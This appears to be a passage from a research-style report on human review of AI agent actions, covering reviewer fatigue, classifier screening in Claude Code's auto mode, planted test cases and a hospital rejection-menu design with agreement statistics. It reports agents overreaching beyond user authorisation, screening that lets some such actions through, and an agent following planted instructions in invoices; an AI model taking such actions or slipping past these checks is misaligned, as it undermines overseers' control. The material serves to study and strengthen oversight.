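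The software should record separately how long the reviewer takes to decide and how long they take to choose a reason. A reviewer who studies a proposal for ten seconds and picks a code in half a second may have known the reason before opening the menu. One who rejects a proposal in one second and then picks the usual code probably hasn't read much of it. In extreme cases, the entries are meaningless, like the nonsense text from the hospitals in Riyadh.

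Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight can feed back into the AI when developers train it on people's responses. A tired reviewer's approvals would then teach the agent that its faulty proposals were good. Without taking any of the reviewer's time, the software can store with each decision how long the reviewer had been working, how many prompts they had answered since their last break and how many were waiting. Developers can later use this data to exclude or discount decisions made by tired reviewers.

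## Reducing the load and checking the reviewers

An organisation whose reviewers miss faults can send them fewer proposals, show them better evidence, change how they supervise the agent or give them more rest. It can also test them. Each remedy helps with only some of the problems that people call fatigue.

| Problem | Remedy aimed at it | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Fewer proposals, each sent to someone who knows the subject | Indirect, from hospital alerts |
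| Habituation | Fewer routine prompts | Indirect; people catch less as prompts accumulate |
| Vigilance decrement | Breaks and rotation | Good in the laboratory, less clear in airports |
| Rare faults | Screening out sound proposals; planted cases with feedback | Good in the laboratory |
| Decision fatigue | A limit on decisions per shift | Very weak, since the problem itself is in doubt |

If the screen doesn't show the fault, none of these will help, and the reviewer needs better evidence.

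### Sorting proposals by harm and reversibility

Letting the agent take harmless or reversible actions without asking reduces the load on reviewers. An edit to a file is easy to undo if the software keeps earlier versions, but nobody can recall an email to an auditor. Reversibility isn't a sufficient test, though, because reading a file of passwords changes nothing, yet the agent could then leak them.

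Claude Code's "auto mode" sorts actions in roughly this way. Actions that can't change anything and edits inside the user's project go ahead. A separate AI model checks the rest and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user authorised. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to manual approval.

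Anthropic reports that this screening blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of the 52 overreaching actions mentioned earlier. That is about nine actions, so the true share could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

The screening has two stages. The first is more cautious, and on its own it would block 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of overreaching ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 actions, assuming that 100 are bad and that every flagged action goes to a person.

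| | Proposals the reviewer sees | Bad ones among them | Bad ones nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 0 |
| First stage only | 935 | 93 (10%) | 7 |
| Both stages | 123 | 83 (67%) | 17 |

Full screening removes almost 99% of the prompts, but 17 bad actions never reach a person. If the reviewer approved 55% of the bad proposals they saw either way, 55 bad actions would go through without screening and 63 with it. Screening therefore makes this system safer only if the lighter load helps the reviewer miss fewer than 46% of the bad proposals they see. That is plausible when two thirds of the proposals are bad and there is far more time for each. The organisation could also let every block stand. Only the 17 bad actions would then go through, but the 40 good actions that the software stopped would stay blocked.

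*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who improves with a lighter load. In one version, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When the software sent this reviewer all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of the actions. This follows directly from the assumed curve, so it isn't evidence about people. (The "reviewers" who reached a kappa of only 0.52 on the same actions were also language models, each playing a different kind of reviewer.)

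Real people seem to be much worse than this even when fresh. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic screening blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

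If the prompts caused that decline, fewer prompts might bring reviewers back to 17%, but there is no reason to expect more than that, because they started at roughly 17%. The decline may have another cause, since the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest all along. People working on someone else's test project also have less to lose than people protecting their own files. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product.

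The testers added very little to the screening. They refused six of the 116 commands that the software let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. This is evidence against relying on a person to catch what the software misses, at least when that person has to read every prompt.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off, so for many users the realistic alternative to auto mode was no review. Anthropic concedes that auto mode's screening is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

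Software can also reduce requests by predicting what a user would allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in various scenarios. Their model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those it was confident about. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, which would make real approval logs unreliable training data.

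### Sending each proposal to the right person

Hospitals have tried redesigning their alerts as well as removing them. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts. They compared designs using the 22 studies that had checked patients' charts for a change after the alert. Prescribers accepted an average of 38.67% of the advice when a pop-up interrupted them and 61.57% when the advice reached them in another way.

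Only seven of the 22 studies covered an alternative to pop-ups. In four of these, the alert went to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber. Matching alerts to roles in this way was the only change that appeared to raise acceptance, based on a plot of the results. Marking pop-ups by level of risk, adding shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for overriding did not appear to help.

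The pharmacists may have succeeded because they dropped the irrelevant alerts, or because a colleague's advice is harder to dismiss than a pop-up. Neither explanation shows that sending proposals to specialists would make AI oversight more accurate, and advice that is accepted can still be wrong. But an accountant can probably judge a payment faster than a programmer can, which matters most when time is short. Sorting an agent's proposals can remove the prompt, whereas a pop-up marked "low risk" still interrupts the doctor, so the poor result for risk levels doesn't count against sorting.

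### More evidence on the screen

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, each used by 20 people who made 12 decisions, for 960 decisions in total. The first screen was a conventional prompt. The second added the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the log, but it also showed a statement above the buttons explaining what approval would do, such as send the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows, and highlighted the log entries that supported the statement.

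| Screen | Unsafe proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Since approvals of harmless proposals fell too, the better screens may simply have made people more suspicious. The usual measure of sensitivity can separate the two effects:

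d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and guessing gives a d′ of 0. On the pooled figures, d′ was about 1.3 with the conventional prompt and about 1.8 with the statement of the consequence. People rejected proposals more readily with the statement, but they also got better at telling unsafe proposals from harmless ones.

Most of the improvement came from having the evidence, whether as a log or as an equally informative statement. It is uncertain whether the statement works better than the log. After adjustment, people with the statement approved unsafe proposals 7.9 percentage points less often than with the log, but the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true difference) runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved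 7 of 30 with each screen.

The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the researchers did not preregister the study. Professional reviewers, who may see far fewer bad proposals, might not keep reading the evidence as carefully.

Time is the other obstacle. A reviewer who gets 300 proposals an hour has 12 seconds for each. They can't spend 33 seconds on every proposal, but they could on the riskiest 5%. Those 15 proposals would take 8.3 minutes, leaving 10.9 seconds for each of the others.

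The software that writes the statement of the consequence can make mistakes, but the participants saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the software identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that there was too little evidence to judge the other six. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending cases like those six to a person, along with a note of what evidence is missing. The seven misses are more dangerous, because a reviewer who trusts the statement has less reason to read the log.

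Better displays can also make people more confident without making them right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in three user studies that people missed errors in the usual list of an agent's steps. The researchers' redesigned display increased people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

### Supervising instead of approving each step

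Experienced users often let the agent run and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also approved actions automatically more often. New users did so throughout about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

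Anthropic describes this as a shift in how people oversee the agent. The figures don't show whether the shift is safe, because an interruption can come after the damage is done. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, or because there is more to interrupt when an agent never stops to ask.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. Fifty-seven percent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People who watch an agent therefore seem to catch mostly inappropriate work, so interrupting is a doubtful substitute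 for approval when an action can't be undone.

Approval wasn't much of a safeguard for these developers either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing the danger doesn't seem to prevent this. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. The data are self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

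Supervising is also hard work. In the same survey, 63% of respondents rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on agents that operate a screen, found that supervisors had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions. When people supervised the agent, they were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Stopping that readily is cautious, but it would disrupt work in a hospital or an accounts department.

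The method of oversight may matter mainly because it changes which problems people see. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods for computer-use agents, in which the method affected people's exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them.

A third option is to review the agent's plan before it starts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among several ways to go beyond approving or rejecting each action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Users seem to engage more with plans, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. Plan review can't catch everything that happens later. In the invoice example, the agent read the planted instructions partway through the task, after any plan would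 have been approved.

Checking only the final result is even riskier, though it was the most common practice among the agents that Zhou, Roy and colleagues surveyed for *When Should Users Check?* (2025). It works for a draft report, which the user can still correct, but not for an email that has already been sent.

### Planted cases

An organisation can't judge its reviewers' performance by how busy or confident they are. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an AI agent's output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They caught far more defects in some tasks than in others, but were about equally confident in all of them.

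Planted cases directly measure whether reviewers catch problems. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, or fails to, the software reveals that the weapon was fake and records the result. For AI agents, the software can change only the text of an approval prompt, as Anthropic did with its testers, so that approving it never runs the dangerous command.

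Planted cases can also improve detection, because they make faults less rare and let reviewers see what they missed. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback. Those were laboratory searches, and the effect may not carry over to reviewing an agent's proposals.

Planting faulty proposals can reduce misses, but it adds to the reviewer's workload. Suppose 3 of the 300 proposals a reviewer judges each hour are faulty. Raising the share of faults from 1% to 10% takes 30 planted cases an hour. If the miss rate fell from 30% to 16%, as in the earlier tool-search experiment, the reviewer would miss about 0.5 real faults an hour instead of 0.9. But the reviewer would have 10% more proposals to judge, with 10.9 seconds for each instead of 12, which could cancel some of the gain. The extra work may be worthwhile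 when a missed fault can kill a patient, but hardly for routine edits to a document.

Measuring a reviewer takes fewer planted cases per hour, but they still add up. The number needed to estimate a miss rate is approximately

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected miss rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a miss rate of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points,

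n = 3.84 · 0.3 · 0.7 / 0.1² = 80.7

so about 81 faulty cases are needed. If the organisation has no idea what the rate is, 97 are enough whatever it turns out to be. Halving the margin to 5 points takes 323.

At three planted cases an hour, a reviewer takes 27 hours to see 81 of them. The result is still too imprecise to rank colleagues. If two reviewers' scores each have a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the difference between them has a margin of about 14, so a gap between 25% and 35% could easily be due to chance. An organisation that only wants to measure the whole team's performance can spread the 81 cases across the team. To compare fresh reviewers with tired ones, it needs about 81 cases in each condition, placed at random times so that the hard cases don't all fall at the end of a shift.

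Some of the planted cases should be sound proposals that look suspicious, so that the organisation can count false alarms too.

Planted cases also have a known reason for rejection, which an ordinary log lacks. If the software plants a drug order on the day before surgery, the right entry is "bad timing", and the organisation can count how often reviewers choose "inappropriate" instead. This is the only method described here for measuring how informative the recorded reasons are. It works best for faults with a clear answer, such as an order that breaks a written rule, because reviewers may reasonably disagree about what is inappropriate.

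The tests have drawbacks besides the time they take. Reviewers may resent them, especially if managers use the scores for discipline, so they should know that planted cases exist, though not when they will appear. A reviewer who has seen many planted cases may also mistake a real emergency for a test. If the planted cases are crude, reviewers will learn to spot the tests instead of the faults. The software also has to keep every planted case out of the agent's training data and the counts of recorded reasons, or the agent will appear to have made the mistakes that the organisation planted.

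### Breaks, rotation and shift length

The evidence for breaks is strongest in work that requires watching for long periods. In Mackworth's clock experiments, observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline. European rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images, but that limit may be stricter than necessary. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) had 22 screeners at an international airport work for up to 60 minutes. Their detection rate held steady under low or average load, but under high load they sped up as the session went on and missed more. For people reviewing AI output from a long queue, this suggests setting session length and work speed together.

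Breaks are less promising as a remedy for habituation. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, which a reviewer answering one every 12 seconds would reach in ten minutes. The testers' prompts may have come more slowly, but no practical schedule could give reviewers a break every ten minutes. Switching to a different kind of proposal might help more.

Rotating reviewers can make some faults harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done. A reviewer who takes over partway through a task knows none of this, and a fault like the one in report.csv is visible only to someone who knows the earlier steps. It is therefore better to change reviewers between tasks, or to show the new reviewer the relevant history before the first decision.

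There is too little evidence on total shift length to support a particular limit. The Swedish nurses' decisions didn't get worse in the predicted ways towards the end of a shift, but their work was more varied than approving commands. An organisation can look for its own limit by comparing reviewers' results on planted cases early and late in the shift, when the proposals and the queue are similar.

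## A worked design for a rejection menu and how to test it

The following example design is for the hospital agent that proposes treatments. Nobody has tested it, and many of its parts are based on findings from other kinds of work.

### The screen and its keys

The screen shows the proposed order in full, with a sentence about what approval would do, such as "If you approve, the patient takes her first apixaban tablet at 6 p.m. today." Below that are the relevant parts of the patient's record, including any scheduled operation. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer unsafe actions when they could see this kind of evidence.

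The reviewer presses A to approve, E to edit the order, P to pass it to a colleague, or the space bar to stop it. The P key replaces "not mine to decide", because a junior doctor who passes an order to a specialist hasn't objected to it.

The space bar stops the order at once and opens a list headed "What is wrong with this order?"

| Key | Label | Line beneath the label | Optional third step |
|---|---|---|---|
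| 1 | Not allowed | A rule forbids this, even if it would help | Which rule? "Patient declined", "Hospital ban", "Law or court order" |
| 2 | Wrong for this case | Allowed, but another choice is better | What makes it wrong? "Bleeding risk", "Dose", "Clash with another drug" |
| 3 | Wrong facts | Something the order relies on is untrue | Which fact? The reviewer clicks it |
| 4 | Can't tell | I need information I don't have | What is missing? "Test result", "Colleague's advice", "Clearer explanation" |
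| 5 | Not now | Right order, but too early or too late | Until when? "Surgeon clears it", "Pick a date", "Too late, drop it" |

A reviewer who already knows what is wrong can press the reason's number without pressing the space bar first. That one keypress stops the order and records the reason, so rejecting takes as many keypresses as approving. This matters because the antibiotics trial suggests that people do less of whatever they have to justify.

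While the list is open, no key approves the order, so pressing the wrong key can't start a bad treatment, though it can delay a good one. By contrast, in older versions of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file change approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment, according to Anthropic's documentation.

If the reviewer presses only the space bar, the order stays stopped and the reason stays blank. The request for a reason then moves to a queue, which the reviewer can open when things are quiet to add a reason or more detail. As a reminder, the queue shows each order exactly as it looked when the reviewer stopped it.

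### The choice of words

Boxwala and colleagues' interviewees wanted labels that were short, specific, suited to the reader and unambiguous. They also pointed out that patients increasingly read their own records, so labels shouldn't insult them. The third step therefore offers "Patient declined" instead of "Patient non-compliant".

The menu uses "Not allowed" instead of "illegal" because online platforms avoided "illegal" as a ground, and doctors may pick a plainer label more readily. The line under "Wrong for this case" starts with "Allowed" to exclude forbidden orders.

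The line under "Not now" covers orders that came too late as well as too early. The line under "Wrong facts" is narrow because intensive care doctors seem to have used "inaccurate warning" even for warnings that were true. Asking the reviewer to click the false fact is a further check, since someone who finds nothing to click has probably chosen the wrong reason.

The menu leaves out "Other" because hospital prescribers often chose it without explaining why. Reviewers could start using "Can't tell" the same way, so its third step prompts them to say what is missing. They can add an objection that fits none of the five options to the queue as a comment, which may show that the menu needs another option.

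The five options appear on one screen because hurried people did better with broad menus, and each has a fixed key because practised users remember positions. "Not allowed" and "Not now" are at opposite ends of the list to prevent the most dangerous mix-up. Half the reviewers get the list in reverse order, which keeps those two apart and reveals any bias towards the first option.

At four words a second, the labels take 3 seconds to read and the lines beneath them take another 9. Reviewers should therefore learn the lines in training, so that during a rush they need to reread them only when unsure.

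### The stored record

This is the entry for a doctor who stops apixaban because the patient has surgery tomorrow.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Start apixaban 5 mg twice a day, first dose at 6 p.m. today |
| Evidence shown | Saved copy of the screen, including the operating schedule |
| Decision | Rejected |
| Code | Not now |
| Detail | Too early; until the surgeon clears it |
| Response time | 6.1 seconds to stop the order, 1.4 more to choose the code |
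| Alternative chosen | None |
| Working conditions | 41 orders since the last break, 7 waiting; list in reverse order |
| Later correction | Empty |

The code is separate from the label on the screen, so the hospital can reword "Not now" without breaking its statistics. Boxwala and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, pairing a standard code with text for the user. They note that analysts would then see only the code, not the specific detail in the text. This design therefore stores the detail in its own field, which the software also needs to determine when to bring the order back.

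If a reviewer goes straight to a number key, the system records only one response time, so the hospital can't separate the time spent deciding from the time spent choosing a code. This makes fatigue harder to study, but better timing data wouldn't justify requiring two keypresses for every rejection.

A later correction never overwrites the original code. If a pharmacist finds the next morning that the patient had also declined the drug, she adds "Not allowed" with her name and the date. The hospital can then compare the two codes to see what a hurried reviewer missed.

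### Three proposals

If the patient has surgery tomorrow, the doctor presses 5 and picks "Surgeon clears it". The software cancels the 6 p.m. dose and leaves the agent's estimate of apixaban unchanged. It also counts the clash with the operating schedule, so engineers can see whether the agent checks the schedule. Once the surgeon clears blood thinners, the agent makes a new proposal from the patient's current record, with a note about the rejection. The old order must not restart by itself, because her condition may have changed.

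Suppose a patient has declined apixaban and has surgery tomorrow. If the doctor notices both problems, he presses 1 and picks "Patient declined", then adds "Not now" as a second reason. The software blocks the order until neither objection applies, so if she changes her mind tonight, the surgery still prevents the first dose. The software also blocks any other proposal of apixaban for her and prompts an authorized colleague to confirm a wider rule against proposing treatments that patients have declined.

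If the doctor notices only the surgery, the log contains only "Not now". The software therefore has to check the patient's record for a refusal before it shows the new proposal after the operation, and the next reviewer has to check too.

If the heart tracing belongs to someone else, the doctor presses 3 and clicks the tracing. The software holds every proposal that relies on it and alerts the staff who maintain the records. They have to do more than delete it, because the tracing shows an irregular heartbeat and is missing from the record of a patient who may need treatment. The rejection doesn't count against the agent's judgment of apixaban.

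Each of these responses needs somebody to receive the message, so the hospital should set up the recipients before it shows the options.

### What current agent tools offer

Most current agent tools record a refusal as a plain no, sometimes with a comment. When Claude Code asks to run a test command, the prompt offers "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" for similar commands, "No", and sometimes "Yes, and switch to auto mode". According to Anthropic, if the user adds a comment to "No", the agent receives it as the reason and continues working. In the main conversation, a "No" without a comment is both the quickest refusal and the most cautious, because it stops the agent's turn.

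OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for developers who build agents, explains that each rejection can include a message to the model. A developer can also reject the same tool for the rest of the run. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes software that lets people approve an action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer the agent's questions. In the editor VS Code, the user presses "Skip" to decline an action (Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*) and then sends a chat message to correct the agent (Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*).

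The Agent Client Protocol is a shared standard for connecting agents to editors and similar programs. Its *Tool calls* documentation defines four kinds of answer: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. The program returns only the chosen option, so the reply has no place for a reason.

| Tool | Refuse once | Explain the refusal | Refuse from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | "No" | Comment, on most prompts | A rule added in a separate dialog |
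| OpenAI's agent toolkit | Reject | Message to the model | Same tool, for the rest of the run |
| LangChain | Reject | Feedback to the model | Not among the four answers |
| VS Code | "Skip" | Separate chat message | Not offered beside "Skip" |
| Agent Client Protocol | Reject once | Not part of the reply | Reject always |
| Hospital illustration | Space bar or a number | Code, then optional detail | After a colleague confirms the rule |

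None of the refusals in the first five rows includes a fixed reason code. Free text can partly replace one, because a language model can read "she has surgery tomorrow" and act on it. The user also benefits immediately from typing it, unlike the doctors in Riyadh, whose comments went into a log. But a hospital needs to count its timing faults and reliably trigger a delay, and free text makes both harder. It therefore makes sense to send the agent both the code and the comment.

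Permanent approval is often easier than permanent refusal. Claude Code users can save a standing approval from the prompt, but a standing ban requires a separate dialog. In a December 2025 copy of Microsoft's *Use tools in chat*, "Allow" could cover a session, a workspace or all future uses, while "Skip" declined one action. In *ACP*, a request on Cursor's user forum, a customer complains about repeatedly having to reject the same tool because Cursor's prompt has no "reject always" option.

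Choosing "Not allowed" should take some extra effort. In Claude Code, a ban takes priority over any permission, and users can't write an exception to it. *Tool permissions* describes the same ranking in the code editor Zed. If a hospital's rules worked like this, one mistaken keypress could block a treatment for everyone, and a doctor couldn't make an exception for a patient who needs it.

Bans can also be too narrow. A Claude Code rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, doesn't stop the same upload written another way. A hospital rule that matched the word "apixaban" would miss an order under the brand name Eliquis, so the rule should refer to the drug's code in the pharmacy system.

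The agent can also apply a reason too widely. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a review screen that saves users' reasons for their edits to a memory file. In the demonstration, a user asked for a lighter style with emoji in one email, and the agent used the same style in its next one. Some users may want that style everywhere, but it could embarrass them in an email to a lawyer. The demonstration wasn't a controlled study, so it doesn't show how often the agent guesses correctly. The Agent Client Protocol recommends stating in the option's name how widely a remembered decision applies. In the hospital, the software could show "Applies to this patient only" after each rejection.

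### Checking that a rejection works

Before testing the menu on people, engineers should check that rejecting an order stops it. LangChain's software lets a developer set a condition for when an action needs review, and it checks that condition again after the reviewer answers. If the condition no longer holds, the action goes ahead whatever the reviewer answered, even a rejection. For example, a hospital might require review of drug orders only for patients with surgery in the next 24 hours. If somebody postponed the operation while the doctor was reading the order, it would go through despite the doctor's rejection.

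The agent also needs to recognise when an action has been rejected. LangChain warns developers not to use its "respond" option to refuse an action, because the agent would treat the message as a successful result. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes some declined actions as ending in an error. An agent could mistake this for a technical fault and retry the action. LangChain's software adds the human decision to the message it creates for a rejected action, which helps the program displaying the message distinguish a rejection from a technical fault. The hospital's tests should include orders that change during the review, lost connections and two answers to the same order.

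### Testing the codes with two groups

The main test is whether different reviewers give the same order the same code, and whether they still do so in a hurry. The hospital could write 140 faulty orders with known answers: 20 "Not allowed", 50 "Wrong for this case", 30 "Not now", 20 "Wrong facts" and 20 "Can't tell". It could then randomly divide 24 doctors into two groups. One group would have 12 seconds per order, or 28 minutes in all, and the other would have no time limit.

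Using separate groups is better than testing each doctor with and without time pressure, because participants in the experiments by Swaroop and colleagues kept hurrying after the timer was removed. The doctors should know that every order in this test is faulty. Otherwise, the hurried group would miss some faults and leave them uncoded, and the hospital would be comparing the groups on different cases.

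The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the codes in the same proportions without looking at the cases. The table shows invented results for two doctors in the hurried group on 100 orders, with only three codes to keep the arithmetic short.

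| | B: Not allowed | B: Wrong for this case | B: Not now | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Not allowed | 15 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| A: Wrong for this case | 2 | 41 | 7 | 50 |
| A: Not now | 1 | 7 | 22 | 30 |
| Total for B | 18 | 52 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 41 + 22 = 78 orders, so pₒ is 0.78. The chance agreement comes from the totals:

pₑ = 0.20 · 0.18 + 0.50 · 0.52 + 0.30 · 0.30 = 0.386

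κ = (0.78 − 0.386) / (1 − 0.386) = 0.64

On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch (1977), 0.64 counts as "substantial" agreement, but they described their own boundaries as arbitrary. With 100 orders, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.77, so one pair of doctors isn't enough. Twelve doctors make 66 pairs, and the hospital can compare the average kappa in each group. (The pairs share doctors and orders, so they don't provide 66 independent results.)

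If the unhurried doctors disagree, the definitions are unclear or the cases are debatable. If the unhurried doctors agree and the hurried ones don't, the definitions are good enough, and the hospital should look at the layout, the evidence on the screen or the pace of work.

Kappa also depends on how common each code is. If two doctors both choose "Wrong for this case" for 95% of orders, they can agree on 92% of them and have a kappa of only 0.16. Both groups should therefore see the same orders, and the hospital shouldn't compare its kappa with one calculated from another hospital's mix of cases.

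### Time, uncertainty and the type of error

Two doctors can agree and both be wrong, so the hospital also has to compare every entry with the known answer. It should count each type of mistake separately, because kappa gives a forbidden order coded "Not now" the same weight as any other disagreement.

Twelve hurried doctors each decide on the 20 forbidden orders, making 240 decisions in total. If none of them picks "Not now", the true rate of that mistake is probably below 3/240, or about 1.3%. This limit is somewhat optimistic because the decisions come from only 12 people. Before it sees the results, the hospital should set the highest rate it will accept.

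Response times can show where the wording fails. If doctors stop an order quickly but take several seconds to choose between "Wrong for this case" and "Not now", those two labels need rewording. The slowest tenth of answers is more useful than the average, because a few difficult choices may barely change an average made up mostly of easy ones.

The test should count how often doctors choose "Can't tell" when the screen contains a clear answer, and how often they invent a different objection when a laboratory result is missing. The hurried group will probably choose "Can't tell" more often, which isn't necessarily a failure, since someone with 12 seconds may not know.

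A second session should mix sound and faulty orders, with half the doctors using this menu and half using a plain reject button. If the menu makes doctors approve more faulty orders, the hospital shouldn't launch it, even if it produces good codes.

### When to merge or split a category

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Unhurried doctors confuse two codes, and the system would respond to both in the same way | Merge them |
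| Unhurried doctors confuse two codes, but the responses differ | Rewrite the labels and test again |
| Only hurried doctors confuse them | Change the layout or allow more time |
| One code often leads to two different repairs | Split it, or ask for the difference in the third step |
| The same comment keeps appearing under "Can't tell" or a blank reason | Consider a new code |
| Doctors rarely use a code | Keep it if missing such a case would be serious |

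The hospital shouldn't merge two codes just to raise kappa. In the example, 14 of the 22 disagreements were between "Wrong for this case" and "Not now". Merging those codes would raise agreement to 92 orders and kappa to 0.74, but the agent might unlearn good treatments it had proposed on the wrong day. Mutual information between the true and recorded reasons is a useful check, because merging cannot increase it.

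To find the weakest category, the hospital can calculate agreement for each code by doubling the number of orders that both doctors gave that code, then dividing by the total number of times the two doctors used it. For "Not now" this is 2 · 22 / (30 + 30) = 0.73, compared with 0.79 for "Not allowed" and 0.80 for "Wrong for this case". The scores are too close for any category to stand out, but "Not now" is lowest, so the hospital would start there, perhaps with a clearer line about orders that need a different dose later.

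The hospital should also hesitate to split a code into two. Even if "too late" is a common reason, doctors can already record it in the third step, so a sixth key would be worth adding only if they often skipped that step.

### What to watch after launch

The test uses alert volunteers and tidy cases, so the hospital should keep checking during real work. It can plant cases with known faults to see whether doctors still catch them and code them correctly. It should also track the share of reasons left blank, the length of the queue and whether each doctor relies more on a favourite code as a shift goes on.

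Postponed orders that come back are another good check. If doctors often reject them the second time as "Wrong for this case", they may have been using "Not now" as a polite refusal. Likewise, if the colleague who confirms rules rejects many of them, doctors are probably pressing "Not allowed" for treatments they merely dislike.

Finally, somebody has to use the answers. A few of Boxwala and colleagues' interviewees suspected that users choose reasons more carefully when they expect someone to act on them. The hospital could send reviewers a short monthly note about the changes their entries led to, such as a corrected allergy record or a new check of the operating schedule. If an answer in the third step has changed nothing after several months, the hospital should stop asking for it.
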